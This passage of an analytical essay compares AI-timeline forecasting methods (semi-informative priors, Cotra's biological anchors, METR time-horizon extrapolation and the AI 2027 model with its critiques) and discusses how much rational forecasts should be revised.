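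The choice of inputs was also partly circular. Davidson says that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to decide what the inputs should be, going back and forth until they fitted. A plausible final figure is therefore poor evidence that the inputs were right.

### Counting researchers or computers instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than one in 1960, so Davidson also defined trials in other ways. A typical research field grows by about 4% a year, and he treated each 4% of growth in the number of AI researchers as one trial. His preferred source suggested growth of 11% a year. That makes 2.75 trials a year, or 44 between 2020 and 2036 instead of 16, and raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

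The estimate rises to 15% when computing power is used as the trial. In one version of this calculation, Davidson assumed that 1% more researchers helps as much as 5% more computation. The 5% came from an OpenAI analysis of a single image-recognition task. In his central case, spending on computation would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop growing. That forecast already looks low. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although that covers everything the company does, not just its largest model.

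Davidson then averaged the different versions. He initially gave each kind of trial a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can't be built 10%, and he says he chose these weights by intuition. He adjusted them for the probability of AGI by 2020 under each version. The average was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious and more aggressive inputs gave ranges of 1–18% for 2036 and 5–35% for 2100.

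Some critics reject the treatment of AI research as a series of trials. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that its probability is unrelated to that of later trials. Treating research as repetitions of the same trial is certainly odd, since each year builds on the last. Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as a sequence of steps that researchers must complete in order. This makes AGI much less likely in the early decades, but the yearly chance eventually comes within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because the number of remaining steps is uncertain in the step model and there may be only one.

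I think this answers the complaint about dice well, but it makes the dependence on the inputs even plainer. If quite different models give similar results once someone has chosen a first-year chance, the results depend mostly on that choice. Epoch AI lists a related weakness, which is that the method hardly responds to small changes in the definition of AGI. Whether a system has to do plumbing could move the real date by decades, but it is hard to say how it should change the 1/300 chance.

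### Starting from the brain

Cotra's method uses much more information about AI. It forecasts transformative AI, which she defined in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

Her model starts with a distribution for how much computation a developer would need to train such a system with the methods of 2020. It then estimates how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount, how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how much somebody will be willing to spend. For each future year, the model compares what the richest project could afford with what training would require. The probability for that year is the share of the distribution that has become affordable.

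Three of these are measurable trends, but nobody can measure the first. Cotra estimated it from biology, so the method is called biological anchors. Her estimate is expressed as a number of arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while a person grows up | about 10²⁴ |
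| Neural network | Training a model that uses roughly as much computation per second as a brain | roughly 10³⁰ to 10³⁷ |
| Genome | Training a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | about 10³³ |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' nervous systems did while humans evolved | about 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime figure of about 10²⁴ operations assumes that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years, which is roughly 10⁹ seconds. The neural-network anchor covers a wide range because it depends on how long a system must act during training before it gets feedback on how well it did. A system guessing the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run a company may have to wait years, so each lesson would use far more computation.

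Cotra combined the anchors using weights that reflected how plausible she found them. The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Strictly, these are chances that training would be affordable, so the system itself would come a little later.)

A simplified version shows what drives the answer. In it, effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, starts at 10²³ operations in 2020 and grows at a constant rate. The table gives the year in which effective compute reaches each of three possible requirements, at two growth rates that come up again below.

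| Requirement | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (lifetime) | 2022 | 2021 |
| 10³⁵ (near the middle of Cotra's range) | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

To get from 10²³ to 10³⁵, effective compute must grow by a factor of 10¹². That takes about 22 years (12/log₁₀(3.6)) if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

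The lifetime anchor has already failed, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the lifetime figure, and economic growth did not increase tenfold. The evolution anchor is still useful for examining very late forecasts. If effective compute keeps growing at even the slower rate, it will pass that anchor's 10⁴¹ operations around the middle of the century. Anyone who is confident that transformative AI is more than a hundred years away therefore has to believe either that this growth will stop or that even that much computation is not enough. Both beliefs are reasonable, but before Cotra's report it was easy to forecast a very late date without noticing that it required one of them.

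The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model only restated the assumption that computers will keep getting cheaper. Scott Alexander replied, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first. But I think thirty more years of exponential growth is a much bolder assumption than thirty years without a meteor strike, and a forecast for 2050 depends completely on that growth.

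In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra revised her forecast to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she now thought that training with quick feedback might be enough. Part of the ten-year change also came from lowering the bar for what counted as transformative.

### How the inputs turned out

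Nobody can score Cotra's date yet, but her report is unusually easy to check because its inputs describe trends that people have kept measuring. Alexander's retrospective compares her inputs with estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how fast the price of computation would fall and how fast companies would raise their spending. This was a considerable success, since few people in 2020 foresaw data centres on today's scale.

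She was badly wrong about algorithms. Her model had them improving by about 30% a year, and Epoch's estimate is about 200%.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Estimated later |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two assumed figures.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. Growth errors also compound, so an error of a factor of 2.3 a year becomes a factor of more than 4,000 after ten years.

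Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that of the model's four parts, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on such a narrow, well-defined test would probably be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years.

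That argument was reasonable, but it pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. The larger problem was the 16-month halving time itself, which corresponds to progress of about 68% a year, far short of 200%. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. By August 2022 a reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was asking whether Cotra still used her old figure, since newer data suggested that efficiency doubled every year.

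Other errors had little effect. Cotra assumed that the training data a model needs grows more slowly than the model does. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in proportion. A model a thousand times larger would therefore need about four times as much data as she had assumed, a small correction in a calculation that spans twelve powers of ten.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had criticised the model for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of distributions. Farmer and Lafond met the same problem with technology costs, where uncertainty about the rate of change comes to dominate long-range forecasts. If Cotra had allowed for a wide range of rates, her distribution would have given a much higher probability to an early date. Alexander notes that her actual distribution gave less than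 10% to timelines as short as the median forecaster's is now.

Davidson's later model of AI takeoff was also updated to give an earlier date. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the original used Cotra's approach to estimate the computation needed, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and predicted AGI in about 2040. It had effective compute growing about 2.5 times a year, but Epoch's figures put the growth at about 12 times a year. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) uses the higher rate, makes one other change, and gives a date of about 2030.

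Alexander presents the shift to 2030 as the result of putting in Epoch's numbers, but by Crox's own account it also depended on a new judgement. Using data to correct the growth rate upward moves the date only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². That cut depends on an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox thought that anything from 1% to 10% was defensible and said that the figure was hard to ground empirically.

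The faster growth may not last. Crox expected the computation used in training to keep growing at that pace only until around 2030, because after that the leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. If transformative AI needs much more computation than Crox thinks, a slowdown could delay it by decades.

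### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for over twenty years, rejected the method when it appeared. He saw no reason to think that the amount of computation in brains, or in evolution, shows how much an AI would need, because engineers won't build minds the way biology did. He also expected somebody to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods wouldn't produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find a better one, so he thought AGI would probably come sooner.

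Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right about the direction but mostly wrong about the reason. As of early 2026, progress had come from the approach Cotra was modelling, with more computation and steadily better algorithms, and no new paradigm had replaced it. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) disagrees. Since about 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them do more computation while answering, as well as during training. GPT-5 may have used only a few times more training computation than GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times more than the last. The paper treats this as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since a model of training costs can't capture it. One commenter replied that extra computation at the answering stage soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't substitute for training for long. I lean towards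 Alexander, because the change was large enough to make a forecast for a particular year wrong but looks small compared with the twelve powers of ten that the model had to cover.

The argument about the anchors themselves is harder to settle. The evolution anchor counts the computation of every animal, and more than 90% of that comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. (Alexander gives the total as 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.) He is impressed that anyone worked this out. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* takes it as a sign that the method was no longer relevant to its subject, because the number of worms in the soil can't affect how hard it is to build a mind.

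Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out. He says the median barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. His critic compares this to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with the return of Christ at one end of the range and the arrival of aliens at the other. Those extremes also cancel out, but including them would raise doubts about the central forecast.

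I think the critic has the stronger argument, because the extreme anchors help to set the 10% and 90% dates even if they don't change the median. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within a decade needs to know the early end of the distribution. In Cotra's model, that end depended partly on how much weight she gave to a lifetime anchor that has since failed.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence* also explains why combining many rough guesses sometimes works. If you estimate the number of car dealerships in America by multiplying and dividing five quantities, each of which may be off by a factor of two in either direction, some errors will offset each other and the answer will typically be within a factor of about five of the true number. This works only if every guess is roughly right and the errors are independent. Cotra's errors about growth mostly pointed the same way, and nobody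 knows whether any of the anchors is roughly right.

The same critic declares that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. That is fair for the algorithmic input, but it is too early to judge the date. People who say that Cotra was twenty years out are comparing her median with what other forecasters believe today, and some of those forecasters use a version of her model. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the date to which she gave a 10% chance, her distribution will score poorly. If the economy is still growing at its usual rate in 2045, that would be evidence against those who now call her forecast a failure.

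## What happens when a trend in AI ability is extended to AGI?

Cotra had to guess how much computation transformative AI would need. Many forecasters now start instead from a trend in what AI systems can do, usually the time horizon, which METR has estimated for models going back to 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But extending this trend to AGI still requires several guesses, and the timeline model behind *AI 2027* shows how much each one matters.

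### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. They pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task about six times. AI systems generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers can fit a smooth curve that relates the AI's chance of success to human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

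GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These figures describe how hard a task GPT-5 can manage, not how long it can work alone, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

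In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve, in which every doubling takes the same time, fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

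Measurement has become harder as models have improved, because METR needs tasks that the best models often fail. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the latest pace. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks help, but METR also has to find out how long people take to do them. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

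### Slope, shape and threshold

A forecaster who extends the trend has to decide how fast the horizon is growing now (the slope), whether that growth will stay exponential (the shape), and how long a horizon would count as AGI or as the full automation of coding (the threshold). The table shows how much each decision affects the forecast, starting from METR's 27-hour horizon. It uses two thresholds from the *AI 2027* model: tasks that take a person 1.5 months (250 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year) and tasks that take ten years (20,000 hours).

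| How the horizon grows | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 22 | 67 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 12 | 34 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less than the last | 10 | 23 |

Counting from November 2026, the dates run from September 2027 to the middle of 2032. (These are 50% horizons. A forecaster who wants 80% reliability has to start from a shorter horizon and will get a later date in every case.)

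Of the three, the slope is the easiest to check. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR overstates every human time by the same factor, it overstates every horizon by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same. At the latest pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by only about four months. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. METR may have introduced one by giving its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

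The choice of period makes a bigger difference. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The choice of tasks also matters. METR reports that when its January update increased the task set from 170 to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 barely changed.

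Nobody knows how long the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up too large a share of spending on computation to keep expanding so quickly. METR's November figure shows no sign of that slowdown.

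### The model behind *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters for the timeline model that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a narrower target than AGI, but in the *AI 2027* scenario it is an early step towards superintelligence.

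The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend in 80% horizons. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, and the central estimate for the next doubling is 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months, while Lifland set it at ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. Each gave a probability of roughly 40–45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and about the same probability to exponential growth. They ran many simulations, drawing most of the inputs at random.

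Under superexponential growth, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65 and so on. The time for n doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) months.

The sum in brackets is a geometric series. Call it S. Multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ, which has all the same terms except that it lacks the 1 at the start and has an extra 0.9ⁿ at the end. Subtracting leaves 0.1 × S = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so

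total time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028. It passes any threshold by then, whatever the starting horizon.

Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or just under 10 doublings. Reaching 20,000 hours from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings. The last row of the table is deliberately absurd.

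| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 trillion years | 52.8 | 238 | 44.8 |

These figures leave out two parts of the model. AI systems speed up AI research as they improve, which makes the dates earlier, and the first superhuman coder may take extra months to become cheap and fast enough, which makes them later.

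Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference delays the forecast arrival by 28 months under exponential growth, but by only 8 months under superexponential growth. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore largely settles the date before a forecaster considers what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

The starting point also has little effect on the forecast. One Reddit user changed the initial horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. With the central values, the superexponential curve goes from 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months in under 45 months, while the exponential curve takes about 17 years.

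### What the critics found and how the authors replied

The Reddit experiment comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later replied in detail in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepting several corrections but standing by the superexponential curve.

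titotal's most straightforward complaint was about fixed inputs. The model allowed for uncertainty in the doubling time, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but every simulation started at exactly 15 minutes, and every superexponential one shortened each doubling by exactly 10%. The fixed starting horizon is a minor fault, since an error of a factor of two costs at most one doubling. The 10% matters far more.

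| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to 1.5-month horizon | Months to 10-year horizon | Upper limit in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

At Lifland's threshold, raising the figure from 5% to 15% changes the date by almost two years. The authors gave no data for choosing 10% over nearby values. Lifland's updated version of the model rightly let the figure vary.

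#### Why growth might accelerate

titotal also objected that nobody had tested the shape of the curve, and that the authors' reasons for it were weak. One of those reasons was that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. titotal pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it really was, so it counts against acceleration if it counts at all. Lifland agreed to remove it. Another was that METR's doubling time for 2024–2025 was only 3.5 months, but that rested on few models and could have been a one-off gain from a new kind of training.

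Another argument is that long tasks differ less from each other than short ones do. The authors guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because it takes fewer new skills. A 10% reduction per doubling roughly matches that guess. titotal found the guess implausible, especially for AI, arguing that an amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs years of experience, and language models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The authors replied that very long tasks mostly depend on the same general skills of planning and carrying work through, so an AI that acquires those skills should improve at tasks of many lengths at once.

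A later statistical study gives this argument some support, though not for the task lengths that matter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty mostly rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

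If difficulty also levels off for tasks that take between a month and a year, steady improvement will look like a sudden acceleration, as *AI 2027* predicts. But Nguyen and Fithian found a level stretch followed by a steep one, and the same could happen again. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the pattern of shorter ones. The METR data in their study stop at tasks of about 30 hours, so nobody can yet say how difficulty changes between a month and a year.

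#### Does a superhuman AI have an infinite horizon?

The authors put most weight on the argument that growth must at some stage become faster than exponential if AI is ever to be better than people at tasks of every length. No task that people can do would be too long for such an AI, so its horizon would be infinite, whereas an exponential curve is finite on every date. The original write-up mentioned this argument with reservations. In their reply, the authors endorsed it and said they should have given superexponential growth more than the original 45%.

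titotal thought the idea of an infinite horizon made little sense, since a task that takes a person a thousand years is an enormous project and there will always be harder ones. The authors answered that titotal was treating the horizon as a measure of a task's inherent difficulty. They measure AI against people, so the AI only has to manage whatever people can manage.

That answers titotal's objection, but the argument still has a gap. METR defines an AI's horizon using a fixed success rate, such as 80%, but people also fail more often at longer tasks. If skilled people succeed at half of all year-long projects and an AI succeeds at 60%, the AI is better than people but its 80% horizon is less than a year. The authors noted this difficulty in 2025, and their later definition deals with it by assuming that a sufficiently capable AI would reach the required success rate on tasks of every length.

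Even with that assumption, the argument doesn't show when the acceleration begins. The horizon could keep doubling every 4.5 months until it reached several years and only then accelerate, in which case it would reach Jurkovic's threshold at almost the same date as on the exponential curve. The claim is also about growth relative to effective compute, not calendar time, so even if it is correct, the horizon may grow more slowly if companies can't keep expanding their computing power.

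#### An error in the code

The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by about 10% and would speed it up much more by the time a superhuman coder arrived. titotal ran the equation backwards and found it implied that progress in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. In the same write-up, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

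The authors traced most of this to an error in how the code filled in the speed-up between the start and the end of the simulation. Correcting it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The corrected model also gave a much more plausible history of research speed, and its superexponential curve fitted METR's older measurements better than before, although the exponential one fitted them worse. The authors admitted they had been lucky, because they hadn't run this check before publishing. Since they hadn't adjusted the curve to pass it, the improved fit is some evidence in its favour. But they warned that METR's older trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

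titotal showed how little such a fit can establish by fitting two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and the difference in how well they fitted was negligible. One was a version of the *AI 2027* curve, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last, and it gave an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months. The authors said they liked this part of the critique and agreed that many different futures fit the data, but they thought it was still worth trying to forecast.

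#### The more complicated method

When people pointed out problems with the time-horizon method, the authors replied that they preferred their second method, which depends less on the curve. It first estimates when AI will score 1.5, which the authors took to be the level of the best human, on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. It then extends the time horizon from that date and adds allowances for five remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real engineering.

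The write-up included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which had AI reaching a score of 1.5 between early 2026 and early 2027. The authors had to assume that scores would level off at 2.0. If they had assumed 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. titotal then found that the simulations didn't use this curve. They used date ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves, and Lifland's extended to January 2031. The write-up listed these ranges in a table, as titotal later acknowledged, and Lifland said that the curve had informed the ranges. Even so, a reader could easily have thought that the data played a larger part than it did. The authors accepted that there were problems with how they had combined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts.

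Together, the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and his co-authors called this a substantial change but a normal one in such a new field, and they are right that 30% is still a large probability. They have since built a different model, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

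### Which curve has fitted better since?

METR has continued to publish 80% horizons, so both curves can be compared with measurements made after the curves were chosen. The table starts each curve at 15 minutes in March 2025 and again leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

| Date | Exponential | Superexponential | Longest 80% horizon METR had measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 32 minutes | 33 minutes | 25 minutes |
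| April 2026 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| May 2026 | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.1 hours |
| December 2026 | 6.4 hours | 16 hours | |
| December 2027 | 40 hours | 1,500 hours | |

The measurements were below both curves until April 2026 and above both in May, after METR published its result for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos. They don't show which curve fits better, because the gap between the curves was still much smaller than the error in the measurements. METR also enlarged its task set between the first row and the second.

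By the end of 2027 the curves will differ by a factor of nearly 40, and the data should easily distinguish them if METR can find tasks that long. But the superexponential curve passes Jurkovic's threshold in August 2027, so if it is correct, clear evidence for it may not arrive until about when the superhuman coder does.

METR's latest doubling time doesn't show which curve is right either. On the superexponential curve, the average doubling time between March 2025 and November 2026 is about 3.6 months, which matches METR's figure. But an ordinary exponential that doubles every 3.6 months matches just as well, and it never becomes infinite. METR's figure also comes from a different set of tasks. To tell the curves apart, METR would have to show that the doubling time is still falling. On the superexponential curve, it falls to 2.5 months by November 2026.

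GPT-5's result in August 2025 was slightly disappointing for the model but far from a refutation. METR reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which a reader of *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose graph had the horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year. But titotal had already established that the graph didn't come from the model, and Lifland had confirmed that the authors drew it only to give a rough idea. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, not 10% as in the model. With the model's central values and no research speed-up, the horizon at the end of 2025 is only about an hour. Members of the AI Futures Project had made the opposite mistake when they presented a new measurement close to the graph's line as weak evidence for the model.

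Cotra's experience shows that one new measurement can mislead even a specialist who works at METR. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, she forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Within weeks METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours. It comes from new tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but her original forecast now looks quite good.

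### How long a horizon would be enough?

More measurements will narrow the uncertainty about the trend's slope and shape, but they won't show how long a horizon an AI needs to count as a superhuman coder, let alone AGI. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster. Like those in other benchmarks, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, which most jobs lack. AI does noticeably worse when people judge its work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

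METR's November report included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could pass a very high threshold on checkable software tasks and still be poor at deciding what research is worth doing, which AGI would have to do well.

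Companies' own records offer a rough idea of the gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported for AI doing real work inside the companies with estimates of what the same models would score on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. (The estimates are indirect, because Naam worked them out from other benchmarks.)

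A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work are also doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach any given level about 18 months after METR's do. A forecaster can allow for this lag by setting a higher threshold, as Lifland did. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. Four months is too short to establish a trend. If the difference persists, though, the gap will keep widening, and no fixed threshold on METR's tasks will correct for it.

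## What do repeated revisions reveal about a forecast?

The AI Futures Project has replaced its April 2025 model and changed its dates several times since, often by more than a year. Forecasters ought to change a forecast when they learn something relevant, so these revisions don't necessarily show that they never knew much, as critics might conclude. One can estimate roughly how much a forecaster who reasons well would revise.

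### How far should a forecast move?

Nadia, a hypothetical forecaster, gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If she expected next year's news to raise her estimate to 30% on average, she would already have reason to say 30% today. That estimate may still change a lot, but she shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed how large the movements should be. They measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and falls to zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster,

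expected (new p − old p)² = old p(1 − p) − expected new p(1 − p).

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a one in four chance that next year's news will take her to 50%, and a three in four chance that it will take her down to 10%. Her average is still 20%. The expected squared movement is ¼ × 0.3² + ¾ × 0.1² = 0.03. Her uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and will average ¼ × 0.25 + ¾ × 0.09 = 0.13, so it also falls by 0.03. (The rule works because the new probabilities average out to the old one, which reduces both sides to the expected square of the new probability minus the square of the old.)

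No uncertainty remains once the event is settled, so all of Nadia's squared movements should add up to 0.16 on average. If she goes from 20% to 50% and back twice, they already add up to 0.36. That could happen to a sensible person once, but if it happened with most of her forecasts, she would be overreacting to news.

There is also a limit on how often a low probability should become a high one. Suppose Nadia starts at 20%. If she is right whenever she raises her forecast to 50%, the event will happen in half of those cases. She should therefore reach 50% no more than 40% of the time. Otherwise the event would happen more than 20% of the time, and her original forecast would have been too low.

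All this applies to the probability of a fixed event, but a median date can drift predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited, the median wait is always 20 years, since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. The median date therefore moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI.

| Year, if AGI hasn't arrived | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2046 |
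|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 2046 | 50% |
| End of 2036 | 2056 | 29% |
| End of 2041 | 2061 | 16% |

The median moves a year later every year, yet each forecast is correct. The probability in the last column falls only because the table leaves out the cases in which AGI arrives. In 2026, there is a 29% chance that AGI arrives within ten years, which would raise that probability to 100%, and a 71% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 29%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes still average 50%.

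A large revision is a sign of a poor forecast only if the forecaster's earlier distribution gave an unreasonably low chance to the evidence that caused the revision.

### Two years earlier in eight months

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Eli Lifland each enter their own estimates into the model and then use their judgement to adjust the result.

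| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These dates moved about two years earlier in eight months, but corrections to the project's April 2025 model had previously delayed Lifland's median for a similar milestone by more than two years. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Some of their apparent reversals come from people comparing a most likely year with a median.

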